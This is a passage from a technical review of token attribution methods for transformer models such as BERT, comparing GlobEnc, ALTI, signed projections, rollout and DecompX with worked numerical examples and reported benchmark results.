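When only the first layer normalization is included, one large gain can dominate the scores, as the worked example shows. Raising the normalization's fourth gain from 1 to 10 changes the token vectors to $(1, 0.5, -0.5, -10)$, $(0.5, 0.5, -0.5, -5)$ and $(-0.5, 0, 0, 5)$. Their shares of the total length move from 0.48, 0.30 and 0.22 to 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, which are almost the same as the shares of the fourth coordinate alone. In the first three coordinates, token 2's vector is still 1.7 times as long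 as token 3's, but this now has little effect on the scores.

A second gain of 0.1 in the fourth coordinate can't fully undo this here, because the second centring happens before the gain is applied and spreads the outlier over all the coordinates. The centring adds a vector of length $a/\sqrt{d}$, where $a$ is the outlier's size and $d$ is the number of coordinates. With four coordinates, that length is half the outlier's size, but with BERT-base's 768 it is less than 4%, so the gains can cancel much more completely.

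Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) had already found, in *BERT Busters*, that the same two coordinates of BERT-base, 308 and 381, have outlier gains in both normalizations. In layer 11, the second normalization's average gain is 0.817, but the gain is 1.671 at coordinate 308 and 0.185 at coordinate 381.

Gains of that size couldn't dominate a vector's length by themselves. One coordinate out of 768 must be about 28 times as large as a typical one to contribute as much to the length as all the others together. So the explanation probably also requires those coordinates to be large before the gain is applied. In support of this, Kovaleva and colleagues report abnormally large values at the outlier coordinates for up to 95% of the tokens in their texts.

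The evidence for cancellation is suggestive but weak. The second normalization has only 4 to 24 outlier gains per layer, so the correlations may rest on few points, and a correlation between gains doesn't show that they caused the collapse. Recomputing the 2021 scores without the outlier coordinates would test this more directly.

Kobayashi and colleagues ran a similar test on the feed-forward network. The network's output is also unusually large in a few coordinates, and the second normalization tends to have small gains there. When they left out the 1% of coordinates with the smallest gains, about eight in BERT-base, the average change the network caused in the scores fell from 0.21 to 0.09. A few coordinates can therefore strongly affect length scores.

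BERT-base depends on these coordinates to predict masked words. Kovaleva and colleagues set the second normalization's gain and bias to zero for coordinates 308 and 381 in all 12 layers, which changes only 48 numbers. The model's loss at predicting masked words rose from 2.30 to 4.53, while doing the same to random pairs of coordinates raised it only to 2.31. But the size of the two coordinates after the first normalization isn't necessarily the right weight for them, because Euclidean length counts every coordinate equally, whatever later components do with it. GlobEnc corrects for the second normalization, but the next layer's matrices can rescale the coordinates again.

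### Whether saliency is a good yardstick

The case for GlobEnc so far rests on its agreement with gradients, which is persuasive only if gradients track what the model uses. Different gradient methods often disagree. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) compared several on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. It used Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on how many pairs of tokens two methods put in the same order. On SST-2, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that compares the network's activations with those for a reference input, had a correlation of 0.05, which means they agreed on the order of barely more than half the pairs. On an older recurrent network trained on the same task, the correlation was 0.87.

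If gradient methods meant to measure the same thing disagree this much on a transformer, scores that correlate highly with one of them could correlate weakly with another. Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using rank correlation to validate attention-based scores. They also doubt that a single ideal ranking exists, since several rankings may each capture part of a model's behaviour.

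Their own results suggest that the methods may disagree less than the low correlations indicate. In one SST-2 sentence, most of the methods highlighted roughly the same words, yet the average correlation was 0.01. A rank correlation gives as much weight to the order of unimportant words as to the order of important ones, so it can be low even when the explanations are similar. Because a high correlation requires agreement over the whole ranking, GlobEnc's 0.77 is also harder to dismiss as chance.

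Ali and colleagues warn that gradient times input can over- or underrepresent some attention heads because it doesn't conserve the total score. Modarressi and colleagues take the length of the product instead of adding up its coordinates, so positive and negative values can't cancel, but they use the same gradients. Taking the length also discards the sign, as GlobEnc does, so neither measure can distinguish a word that supports the predicted class from one that counts against it. Some of the agreement between the two measures may come from both discarding the sign.

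The single-layer check is inconclusive because Hidden Token Attribution is also based on gradients. An independent test would have to measure the effect of changing the input, or use a task where the important word is known in advance.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* makes this objection to GlobEnc and uses grammatical agreement as such a task. Without rollout, GlobEnc did poorly at identifying the word that determines the correct form, and even with rollout its scores were almost unrelated to the effect of blanking out words. In these experiments BERT filled in a masked word, while GlobEnc's original tests used sentence classification, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

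The component tests are still useful for comparing versions of the same method. The drop from 0.73 to −0.21 and the recovery to 0.77 are unlikely to be accidents of an imperfect measure, especially since the same pattern appears in three models and on three tasks. The advantage of 0.04 over leaving out both normalizations is much less certain, and a different gradient method might well reverse it.

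## Scoring tokens by closeness to the output: ALTI

GlobEnc corrects length scores by including more of the layer. Ferrando and colleagues' ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions) covers only the attention block and scores each token's contribution by its closeness to the block's output instead of its length.

### The case against length

One objection to length is that it ignores direction. This would hardly matter if all token vectors pointed the same way, since a longer vector would then always add more to the output. Transformers do produce vectors that point in similar directions. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) found that in almost every layer of BERT and GPT-2, the vectors of all words lie in a narrow cone. In GPT-2's last layer, the cosine similarity of two random words is close to 1 on average. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors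 with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.)

On 500 SST-2 examples, Ferrando and colleagues found that the attention block's outputs were very similar to one another, but the token vectors were spread more widely and, in the first layers, pointed in almost random directions. Vectors that point in different directions can cancel when added, so two tokens with equally long vectors may affect the output quite differently.

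The other objection concerns outlier coordinates, which also distort length scores when the second normalization is missing. Euclidean length squares each coordinate, so a few large ones can largely determine it. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that one to five coordinates often dominate both cosine similarity and Euclidean distance in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. When they removed a single coordinate from BERT's layer 11 vectors, the new similarities explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones.

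The two objections overlap, because the same few coordinates cause most of the narrow cone. In layer 11 of BERT, one coordinate supplied 88% of the average similarity between random tokens, so the outputs may look alike mainly because they share one large value. The case for considering direction is based on how widely the token vectors are spread, so it doesn't depend on why the outputs look alike.

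It is less clear how much weight outlier coordinates deserve. Timkey and van Schijndel set individual coordinates to zero and measured how much the predicted words changed. The coordinates that dominated similarity dominated the predictions less, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's last layer. But when Kovaleva and colleagues disabled BERT-base's two outlier coordinates after fine-tuning it on SST-2, its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 71.7%. Disabling random pairs made almost no difference. Disabling the outliers before fine-tuning lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points, so the model can learn to do without them. Newer language models have outlier coordinates too, and *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that they favour the prediction of frequent words. A good score should probably give these coordinates some weight, but less than squaring does.

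### The score

ALTI measures distance with the L1 norm, written $\|v\|_1$, which adds up the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. A token's raw score is the output's L1 length minus the L1 distance between the token vector and the output. ALTI sets negative raw scores to zero and divides each score by the total over all tokens:

$$c_{i,j} = \frac{\max\left(0,\; \|\tilde{x}_i\|_1 - \|\tilde{x}_i - t_{i,j}\|_1\right)}{\sum_{m=1}^{n} \max\left(0,\; \|\tilde{x}_i\|_1 - \|\tilde{x}_i - t_{i,m}\|_1\right)} .$$

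Subtracting the distance from the output's L1 length gives a token vector of zero a raw score of zero. The highest possible raw score is the output's L1 length, which a token vector gets when it equals the output.

In the worked example, the output is $(1, 1, -1, -1)$, with an L1 length of 4.

| | Token vector | L1 distance to output | Raw score | ALTI share | Share of total length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
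| Token 1 | (1, 0.5, −0.5, −1) | 1 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Token 2 | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | 2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Token 3 | (−0.5, 0, 0, 0.5) | 5 | −1 | 0 | 0.22 |

Token 3 pulls against the output in the first and last coordinates. It gets a substantial share by length, but ALTI gives it nothing.

The shares for all positions form a matrix whose rows each sum to one, and ALTI combines layers by multiplying these matrices, a method called rollout. Rollout assumes that each vector is a weighted average of the previous layer's vectors, with the shares as weights, as Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues explain in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023). This is a simplification, since the block also transforms the vectors before adding them.

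### What each coordinate adds

The raw score is a sum over coordinates, which makes it easy to see what it rewards. If the output has the value $o_k$ at coordinate $k$ and the token vector has $t_k$, that coordinate adds $|o_k| - |o_k - t_k|$ to the raw score. For an output value of 1, this gives:

| Token's value | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added to raw score | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |

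A value with the same sign as the output counts in the token's favour, and one with the opposite sign counts against it by the same amount. Credit peaks when the token's value equals the output's, and every unit beyond that point takes one unit away. In symbols, with $s_k$ for the sign of a nonzero $o_k$,

$$|o_k| - |o_k - t_k| = s_k t_k - 2\max\left(0,\; s_k t_k - |o_k|\right) .$$

If the biases are zero and no token overshoots the output in any coordinate, the raw scores add up to the output's L1 length, as they do in the example ($3 + 2 - 1 = 4$).

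Because ALTI penalizes overshooting, a token's score can depend on how finely its vector is split. Token 1's vector is the sum of a residual part, $(1.25, 0.25, -0.75, -0.75)$, and an attention part, $(-0.25, 0.25, 0.25, -0.25)$. The whole vector scores 3, but the two parts score 2.5 and 0 separately. The total is lower because the residual part overshoots the output in the first coordinate. Token 1's share would drop from 0.60 to 0.56 without any change in the model. This matters for *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024), which applies ALTI's formula to GPT-2 and Llama 2. It scores the residual connection and each head separately, then adds up the scores that belong to the same token.

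Suppose again that the fourth gain is 10 instead of 1. The raw scores become 12, 6.5 and −5.5, and the shares are 0.65, 0.35 and 0. The fourth coordinate still dominates, supplying 10 of token 1's 12 points. But token 3's large value there has the wrong sign, so it lowers token 3's score. When tokens are scored by length, the same value raises token 3's share from 0.22 to 0.25. Euclidean distance would give the same shares as L1 distance, so in this example the improvement comes from measuring distance to the output instead of length.

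The L1 norm helps more when there are many coordinates. If one coordinate in a vector of 768 is 28 times as large as each of the others, it accounts for about half of the squared Euclidean length but only 3.5% of the L1 length.

Scores based on closeness to the output also depend on the biases, unlike scores based on length. A normalization bias of $(-2, 0, 0, 2)$ would change the example's output to $(-1, 1, -1, 1)$ without changing the token vectors. The raw scores would then be −1, 0 and 1, and token 3 would get the entire share because it resembles a vector that no token produced. A bias this large relative to the tokens is an extreme case. Measuring closeness to the sum of the token vectors, without the leftover term $e_i$, would avoid the problem.

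### What clipping discards

Clipping gives a token that opposes the output the same zero share as a token that contributes nothing. Tokens 1 and 2 add up to $(1.5, 1, -1, -1.5)$, and token 3 shrinks the first and last coordinates of that sum by a third, but its ALTI share is zero.

Clipping makes the shares easier to combine across layers, because non-negative shares that sum to one behave like proportions, and so do their products. Signed shares can exceed one. If a token had a share of 1.5 in its own position in each of 12 layers, its score along that path would be about 130, and other paths would have to cancel the excess.

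A more serious problem arises when large vectors cancel. The earlier vectors $(3, 0)$, $(-2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ add up to $(1, 1)$. Their raw scores are −1, −2 and 1, so ALTI assigns the entire contribution to $(0, 1)$. Yet the other two vectors produce the whole first coordinate of the output, and removing $(3, 0)$ with the rest fixed would change the output to $(-2, 1)$. ALTI gives $(3, 0)$ zero because it overshoots the output and $(-2, 0)$ zero because it opposes it, so the two cases look the same in the final scores.

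Any token vector more than twice as long as the output gets a score of zero, whatever its direction, because it must lie further from the output than the origin does. If every token vector lies further away than the origin, as with $(3, -2)$ and $(-2, 3)$, the formula divides zero by zero.

Such extreme cancellation is probably uncommon in BERT-base. A token's own vector there is on average much longer than the combined vector from all the other tokens, so the output lies fairly close to the token's own vector. Smaller negative contributions could still be common, and counting how often clipping removes them would show how much information ALTI loses.

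### The signed projection

The signed projection keeps the negative contributions. It measures how much of the output a token supplies along the output's own direction:

$$p_{i,j} = \frac{t_{i,j} \cdot \tilde{x}_i}{\|\tilde{x}_i\|^2} = \frac{\|t_{i,j}\|}{\|\tilde{x}_i\|}\,\cos\left(t_{i,j}, \tilde{x}_i\right) .$$

Mickus and colleagues used this score in 2022 to compare BERT's components because they wanted one that responds to both direction and relative size. *Why bother with geometry?* (Mickus and Vázquez, 2023) points out the second form, which separates the two. Token 1's vector is 0.79 times as long as the output and has a cosine similarity of 0.95 to it, so its score is 0.79 × 0.95 = 0.75.

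The scores of all the terms sum to one, because the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products. For the same reason, splitting a token's vector into smaller parts never changes the token's total score. For example, token 1's residual part scores 0.75 and its attention part scores 0.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of total length | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| ALTI | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
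| Signed projection | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| Share of total length, fourth gain 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| ALTI, fourth gain 10 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Signed projection, fourth gain 10 | 0.99 | 0.50 | −0.49 |

With all gains at 1, dividing ALTI's raw scores by 4 gives exactly the signed projections, because every output coordinate has the same size and no token overshoots. The only remaining difference is that ALTI removes the negative score and rescales the others. With the outlier, the large coordinate counts even more in the projection, which weights each coordinate by the output's value there. The fourth coordinate alone would give 1, 0.5 and −0.5, nearly the same as the full result. The projection therefore resolves the objection about direction but not the one about outliers.

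For the attention alone, Cunningham and Muça Cirone write the projection as the product of the attention weight, the relative length of the transformed vector and its cosine similarity to the output. For tokens after the first in Llama 3.1 8B, attention weights alone explained 45% of the variance in the projection. Multiplying them by relative length raised this to 58%, while multiplying them by cosine similarity instead raised it to 83%. Direction therefore explains more of the projection than length does, at least within the attention.

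They also found a case where opposition seems to be useful. The first token's transformed vector points slightly against those of the other tokens, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, while the others average about +0.2 with one another. When they shrank the first token's vector towards zero in layers 2 to 30, the model's predictions became steadily worse. A score that ignores opposition could miss this effect. However, the first token's average projection onto the output was still positive, at 0.14, so ALTI wouldn't necessarily give it a score of zero.

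Cunningham and Muça Cirone criticize ALTI, arguing that a distance can't separate helpful from opposing contributions and can't be normalized in a principled way. But they describe only the plain L1 distance. ALTI subtracts that distance from the output's length before clipping, which separates a vector that agrees with the output from one that opposes it, as token 3 shows. The criticism still applies to overshooting and opposing vectors, which can both score zero.

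Their deletion tests, which didn't include ALTI, ranked tokens by the absolute value of the projection, so a strongly opposing token counted as important.

### Distance, norm and the second normalization

Ferrando and colleagues tested their choices by deleting tokens and measuring how the model's predicted probability changed. Comprehensiveness is the average drop in probability after removing the highest-scoring tokens, at several cut-offs up to 50% of the text, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those tokens, so lower is better. They used SST-2, longer film reviews from IMDB, business reviews from Yelp, and a task where the model predicts whether a hidden verb in a Wikipedia sentence is singular or plural.

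To separate the effect of using distance instead of length from the effect of the choice of norm, they compared length scores with a version of ALTI that uses Euclidean (L2) distance, applying rollout to both. The table gives comprehensiveness, with standard ALTI, which uses L1 distance, in the last column.

| Model and task | Length | L2 distance | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 0.134 | 0.300 | 0.317 |
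| BERT, IMDB | 0.148 | 0.286 | 0.308 |
| BERT, Yelp | 0.082 | 0.212 | 0.221 |
| BERT, verb agreement | 0.273 | 0.374 | 0.372 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 0.168 | 0.230 | 0.269 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 0.133 | 0.203 | 0.266 |
| RoBERTa, Yelp | 0.064 | 0.108 | 0.138 |
| RoBERTa, verb agreement | 0.275 | 0.379 | 0.390 |

Replacing length with distance improves every result, including those for DistilBERT and all the sufficiency scores. For BERT on SST-2, comprehensiveness more than doubles and sufficiency falls from 0.180 to 0.045.

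Distance itself may not cause the whole improvement. The length scores include only the first normalization, a version that did badly in GlobEnc's tests. GlobEnc, which adds the second normalization, reached 0.174 for BERT on SST-2, so leaving out that normalization explains only a small part of the gap to 0.300. The distance version also clips negative scores and makes each row sum to one, and the length formula does neither. Testing length scores with rows that sum to one, or distance scores without clipping, would show which change matters most.

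Switching from L2 to L1 helps much less. In BERT it raises comprehensiveness by 0.02 at most, and on verb agreement L2 does slightly better. Sufficiency is nearly the same for both norms in BERT. In RoBERTa the gains reach 0.06, and DistilBERT gains 0.03 to 0.05.

Ferrando and colleagues suggest that L1 helps BERT less because its vectors point in less similar directions. This fits measurements by Timkey and van Schijndel, in which the highest average similarity for any layer was 0.51 in BERT and 0.75 in RoBERTa. A few coordinates cause most of that similarity, so the L1 norm may help BERT less because BERT has milder outliers to correct.

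They also added the second normalization to ALTI and repeated the deletion test with ten BERT models on SST-2. The effect was negligible, and they report similar patterns for other models and datasets. In GlobEnc's tests of length scores, by contrast, adding the second normalization to the first restored the agreement with gradients. The difference may arise partly because a large gain stretches the output along with the token vectors, so the large coordinate mainly helps tokens that agree with the output there. In the worked example, raising the fourth gain to 10 leaves ALTI's ranking clear but makes tokens 2 and 3 almost equal by length. However, the two findings come from different tests, correlation with gradients for GlobEnc and deletion for ALTI.

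### Agreement across ten training runs

An attribution method should ideally give the same scores for two models that compute the same function. Ferrando and colleagues tested this with ten BERT models that differed only in their random weights before pre-training. They fine-tuned all ten on SST-2 and compared the explanations for every pair.

One comparison listed the 25% of tokens with the highest scores in each model and used the Jaccard similarity of two models' lists, which is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For a 20-token sentence, each list has five tokens, and if they share three, the similarity is $3/7 = 0.43$. The other comparison used the rank correlation over all tokens. ALTI's explanations agreed more across models than those of the gradient-based methods on both measures.

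Agreement across the ten models is a weak test of accuracy, because a method that always chose the first quarter of the sentence would get a perfect Jaccard similarity. The models also don't compute exactly the same function. Two of them can classify a review the same way but rely on different words, and a good method should then give different scores. The agreement result is more useful alongside the deletion tests, which a method that always chose the same positions would probably fail.

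Mickus and Vázquez found much less stability when they split the vectors of translation models. They trained three Russian-to-English models that differed only in their random seed, and three more models on wider groups of languages. They split the decoder's vectors into parts from the source sentence, the translation so far and the biases, then tracked each part's relative length and cosine similarity during training. Pairs of Russian-to-English models were not significantly more alike than the other pairs (p-values from 0.22 to 0.50). A second split, by type of component, gave significant differences for some parts.

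The two results are compatible. ALTI's test compares rankings of tokens within the same sentence, which can stay similar even if the underlying lengths and angles change between training runs. Mickus and Vázquez also didn't measure individual tokens. But their results are a reason to be cautious about interpreting the exact size of a share measured in a single model.

### One set of scores for every class

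Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that ALTI traces how input tokens mix into the final vector of the classification token but doesn't include the classifier that turns this vector into a prediction. ALTI therefore gives only one set of scores per text, while gradient-based methods can produce a separate set for each class.

In one Yelp example, the review calls the food "okay" and the shop "depressing", and the writer doesn't plan to return. ALTI highlights "depressing" and the phrase about not returning, which fits the model's negative prediction. The scores would be the same for the positive class, and they can't show whether "okay" counted for or against the prediction. A reader has to infer this from the meaning of the words.

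A signed projection onto the final vector would avoid clipping, but it would still only show whether a token's contribution points in the same direction as that vector, and the classifier might not use most of the vector's coordinates. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, left ALTI out of their comparison partly because methods of this kind usually aren't tied to a particular class or predicted word. In 2023, Ferrando and colleagues addressed this problem for language models with ALTI-Logit, which measures how much each token raises or lowers the score of a chosen next word.

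## Following the decomposition through feed-forward networks and later layers

GlobEnc and ALTI score one layer at a time, and neither includes what the feed-forward network adds. That network can't move information between positions, but it can strengthen one token's contribution to the mixture it receives and weaken another's.

Both methods also rely on rollout, which keeps only one number for each pair of positions, to trace scores from later layers back to the input.

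### What rollout loses

In the worked example, token 3's vector at position 1 is $(-0.5, 0, 0, 0.5)$, whose length is 22% of the total. Suppose another head brings token 3 to position 2 with the opposite sign, as $(0.5, 0, 0, -0.5)$, and its share there is also 22%. If the next layer averages the two positions, the two vectors cancel. Rollout instead averages the two shares, which can't cancel because they are never negative, so it still gives token 3 a share of 22%.

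Rollout also assumes that a later layer takes the same proportion of every token's part. Suppose the next layer reads only the second coordinate of the vector at position 1. Tokens 1 and 2 each supply 0.5 of that coordinate and token 3 supplies nothing, but rollout still uses the old shares of 0.48, 0.30 and 0.22.

Over many layers, repeated averaging tends to make all positions look alike. The small rollout example had rows $(0.8, 0.2)$ and $(0.3, 0.7)$, whose first entries differ by 0.5. After two layers the difference was 0.25, and after 12 identical layers it would be about 0.0002. Rola found this in the vision model DINOv2-L, where attention rollout over 24 layers gave nearly equal rows for every image patch. The coefficient measuring how much the rows differ was 0.0022, where zero means no difference. Yet the model's patch vectors support tasks such as labelling individual pixels, which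 would be impossible if the vectors had become interchangeable. Score matrices that give each position more weight on itself converge more slowly, but their rows still tend to become alike.

### Carrying vectors from layer to layer

DecompX avoids rollout by carrying the vectors themselves through the model. Let $v^{\ell}_{i,k}$ be the part of the vector entering layer $\ell$ at position $i$ that belongs to input token $k$. At the start, each position's vector belongs entirely to its own token. In every later layer,

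$$x^{\ell}_i = \sum_{k=1}^{n} v^{\ell}_{i,k} .$$

The attention and the first residual connection then give token $k$ the following part, before biases:

$$v^{\ell}_{i,k} + \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha^h_{i,j}\, v^{\ell}_{j,k}\, W^h_V W^h_O .$$

The inner sum collects token $k$'s information from every position that holds some of it. If two positions hold opposite vectors, they cancel here as they do in the model. The residual connection is also split among the tokens whose information it carries, instead of being credited entirely to token $i$. This split answers the objection that the context-mixing ratio counts earlier context as the token's own.

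Both layer normalizations use the shared divisor from the single-block split. The feed-forward network needs a new rule for its activation function, which acts on each of the network's internal coordinates, or neurons.

Suppose the tokens supply $s_1, \dots, s_n$ to a neuron's input, which adds up to $s$. Modarressi and colleagues draw a line through the origin and the observed point $(s, f(s))$, and use its slope for every part:

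$$f(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{f(s)}{s}\, s_k .$$

BERT's activation function is $f(s) = s\,\Phi(s)$, where $\Phi(s)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $s$. The slope $f(s)/s$ is therefore $\Phi(s)$. If two tokens contribute 2 and −1, the total is 1 and the slope is 0.84, so their parts of the output are 1.68 and −0.84.

Modarressi and colleagues assume that the activation function passes through zero and never decreases. BERT's activation function decreases slightly for some negative inputs, but they ignore this because the values are small. The contributions still add up to the function's output, and the slope used to split it (output divided by input) stays positive.

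The rule has the same weakness as frozen attention weights. Suppose two tokens contribute 1 and −2 to a neuron's input. The total is −1, the slope is 0.16, and the parts are 0.16 and −0.32. Without the second token, the neuron would have produced 0.84 instead of −0.16. The second token therefore lowered the output by 1.00, but its part is only −0.32.

### Dividing the biases and reaching the prediction

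DecompX also divides every bias among the tokens. If $z_k$ is token $k$'s part just before the model adds a bias $b$, the token receives $\omega_k b$, with

$$\omega_k = \frac{|b \cdot z_k|}{\sum_m |b \cdot z_m|} .$$

For the three token vectors in the worked example and a bias of $(0.4, 0, 0, 0)$, the dot products are 0.4, 0.2 and −0.2, so the tokens receive 50%, 25% and 25% of the bias. Token 3 receives the same share as token 2, even though its dot product with the bias is negative.

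Modarressi and colleagues reason that a bias affects a part most when the part is long and aligned with the bias. They say other rules are possible and preliminary results favoured this one. Without the absolute values, the weights in this example would be 1, 0.5 and −0.5. In other cases, they could become very large if the dot products summed to nearly zero.

At the last layer, the classification token's vector is the sum of one vector per input token. DecompX passes these vectors through the classification head, the small network that turns the final vector into a score for each class. DecompX handles the head's activation function with the same slope rule. The result is one signed number per token and class, and the numbers for a class add up to the model's score for that class.

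Only the matrix multiplications and residual connections can be split among the tokens in only one way. How to treat the attention weights, the normalization's divisor, the activation's slope and the biases depends on convention. Each convention preserves the sum exactly, but so would many others, and a different one could change the tokens' scores considerably.

### How much each step improves the scores

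Modarressi and colleagues tested DecompX on BERT-base models fine-tuned for SST-2, MNLI, HateXplain and QNLI (deciding whether a sentence answers a question). They replaced the highest-scoring tokens with mask tokens and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. BERT was trained with mask tokens, so masking words should disturb the model less than deleting them. The table gives the drop averaged over all masking levels, where higher is better.

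| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc with feed-forward network | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| DecompX without biases | 0.635 | 0.705 | 0.437 | 0.615 |
| DecompX without feed-forward network | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
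| DecompX without classification head | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |

DecompX beats GlobEnc by 0.11 to 0.32 and ALTI by 0.10 to 0.21. It also did better in two other tests. When all but the top 10% of tokens on SST-2 were masked, accuracy fell from 92.9% by 2.6 points with DecompX, compared with 7.3 points with the next best vector-based method and 15.6 with the best gradient-based one. In the other test, new classifiers were trained on only the highest-scoring tokens (20% of the text for single sentences and 40% for pairs). On SST-2, their accuracy was 92.2% with DecompX's tokens, 88.3% with ALTI's and 72.4% with GlobEnc's. On HateXplain, DecompX's lead over ALTI was small (66.3% to 64.7%).

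In the ablations, vector propagation seems to explain less of this lead than one might expect. To isolate its effect, Modarressi and colleagues point to the comparison between DecompX without the classification head and GlobEnc with the feed-forward network. Both include the whole layer and score tokens by vector length, but DecompX carries vectors between layers while GlobEnc uses rollout. Propagation is better by 0.03 to 0.06 on three tasks and worse by 0.04 on SST-2. ALTI with rollout also beats DecompX without the classification head on SST-2 and HateXplain.

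Including the classification head makes a much larger difference, raising the SST-2 result from 0.288 to 0.627. This is partly because the test measures the probability of one class, and only scores that include the head can separate tokens that support that class from tokens that oppose it. In one MNLI example, GlobEnc and ALTI highlight the words "or bolted", although the model predicted that the second sentence follows from the first. DecompX shows that these words mattered for a different class, contradiction.

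The gradient methods in the table use the length of each token's gradient vector, which discards the sign. A signed version was possible and might have come closer to DecompX. But DecompX can include the classification head this way only because it keeps a vector for each token, and the head can't be applied to a rollout score, which is a single number.

Including the feed-forward network in the decomposition improves results on three tasks and makes almost no difference on QNLI. Dividing the biases among the tokens slightly worsens results on three of the four. Modarressi and colleagues keep the biases because the scores then have a meaningful zero, and because the separator token otherwise receives too much weight in their examples. That is a reasonable argument for readability, but these tests can't confirm it because they never mask the special tokens.

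The experiments also covered RoBERTa-base, but all of them used English classification tasks. The researchers lacked the resources to test models such as GPT-2 and T5. Carrying the vectors takes a lot of computation, because the linear maps in each layer must process one vector per input token at every position, or 128 vectors instead of one for a 128-token text.

### What the feed-forward network does within a layer

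Kobayashi and colleagues extended their analysis to the feed-forward network in 2023. They wanted to see how each component changes the length scores within a single layer, so they didn't carry the vectors into later layers.

For the activation function they used integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. Applied to one neuron, the method gives token $k$

$$s_k \int_0^1 f'(as)\, da = s_k\, \frac{f(s) - f(0)}{s} = \frac{f(s)}{s}\, s_k ,$$

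because the function sees only the total, and $f(0)$ is zero. This is exactly DecompX's rule. Kobayashi and colleagues describe DecompX as using "a coarse linear approximation" and their own method as free of approximation, but the two formulas divide the activation in the same way. The real difference is in the biases, which they keep as a separate term. They also computed the integral numerically and warn that their method would be costly for models with billions of parameters. The closed form needs only one division per neuron, so it would avoid part of that cost.

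They also tried Shapley values, which average a token's effect over every order in which the tokens could be added. For inputs of 1 and −2, the Shapley values are 0.36 and −0.52, while integrated gradients give 0.16 and −0.32, so Shapley values give more credit to the token that switches the neuron off. In BERT-tiny, the two methods gave similar overall results on ten short texts, but for a text of 15 tokens, Shapley values took more than 15 minutes and integrated gradients took less than a second.

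The main experiments covered 11 masked language models and two small decoders, GPT-2 and OPT-125M. On average, the feed-forward network changes the scores less in GPT-2 than in BERT-base (0.15 versus 0.21). The largest changes are in layer 3 and layers 9 to 11 of BERT, and in the early layers of GPT-2.

The researchers compared the scores before and after the feed-forward network to see what it strengthens, and labelled the 50 most amplified token pairs in each layer. Many were pieces of the same word, parts of a compound or a name, or repetitions of the same token. In the sentence "Tokyo is the capital of", followed by a masked word, the feed-forward network in BERT's last layer increases the contribution of "Tokyo" to the masked position. Simple co-occurrence doesn't explain the pattern, since it correlated only weakly with the amplification (0.06 to 0.14). One researcher did all the labelling,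 so the categories are best treated as a description of what stood out.

The second residual connection and the small gains in the second normalization then undo much of the feed-forward network's effect. In BERT-base layers where the network had a strong effect, the correlation between a coordinate's gain and its average size in the network's output was between −0.45 and −0.78. Leaving out the 1% of coordinates with the smallest gains reduced the network's effect in GPT-2 from 0.15 to 0.02, a larger reduction than in BERT. In RoBERTa, linear correlations were weak, but rank correlations were stronger.

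The appendix formula incorrectly assigns the second residual connection to token $i$ alone, as if it were the first. The second connection carries every token's vector, so the parts as printed wouldn't add up to the layer's output. The mistake may only be in the text, but a reimplementation should add each token's own vector to that token's part.

Kobayashi and colleagues interpret the weakening as a sign of redundancy. That interpretation may be too strong, because they measured changes in length scores, which a few large coordinates can dominate. Removing the feed-forward network from DecompX lowered its SST-2 result by 0.13, so the part of the network's effect that survives can matter for a prediction. Small changes can also accumulate over 12 layers.

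### Other ways to divide a neuron's output

Later methods keep most of DecompX's approach but disagree about how to divide a neuron's output. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, propagate vectors through Llama and Qwen models with up to 70 billion parameters. The vectors can belong to tokens, attention heads, neurons or chosen directions. DePass fixes the attention weights and each neuron's activation, then divides the activation among the parts with a softmax:

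$$\text{share of part } k = \frac{\exp(s_k)}{\sum_m \exp(s_m)} .$$

Chen and colleagues use proportional shares in UNPACK, like DecompX, but limit how far cancellation can inflate them. They divide by at least 0.8 times the sum of the parts' absolute values. For a neuron that receives 2 from one token and −1 from another, with BERT's activation function, the rules give these shares of its output:

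| Rule | Token supplying 2 | Token supplying −1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common slope (DecompX; Kobayashi and colleagues) | 200% | −100% | 100% |
| Shapley value | 176% | −76% | 100% |
| Softmax (DePass) | 95% | 5% | 100% |
| Proportional with a limit (UNPACK) | 83% | −42% | 42% |

DePass never assigns a negative share, even to a token that pushes the neuron's input down. A token that contributes nothing to the input also gets a share, because $\exp(0) = 1$. If one token contributes 2 and 100 others contribute zero, the formula assigns 93% of the neuron's output to those 100 tokens.

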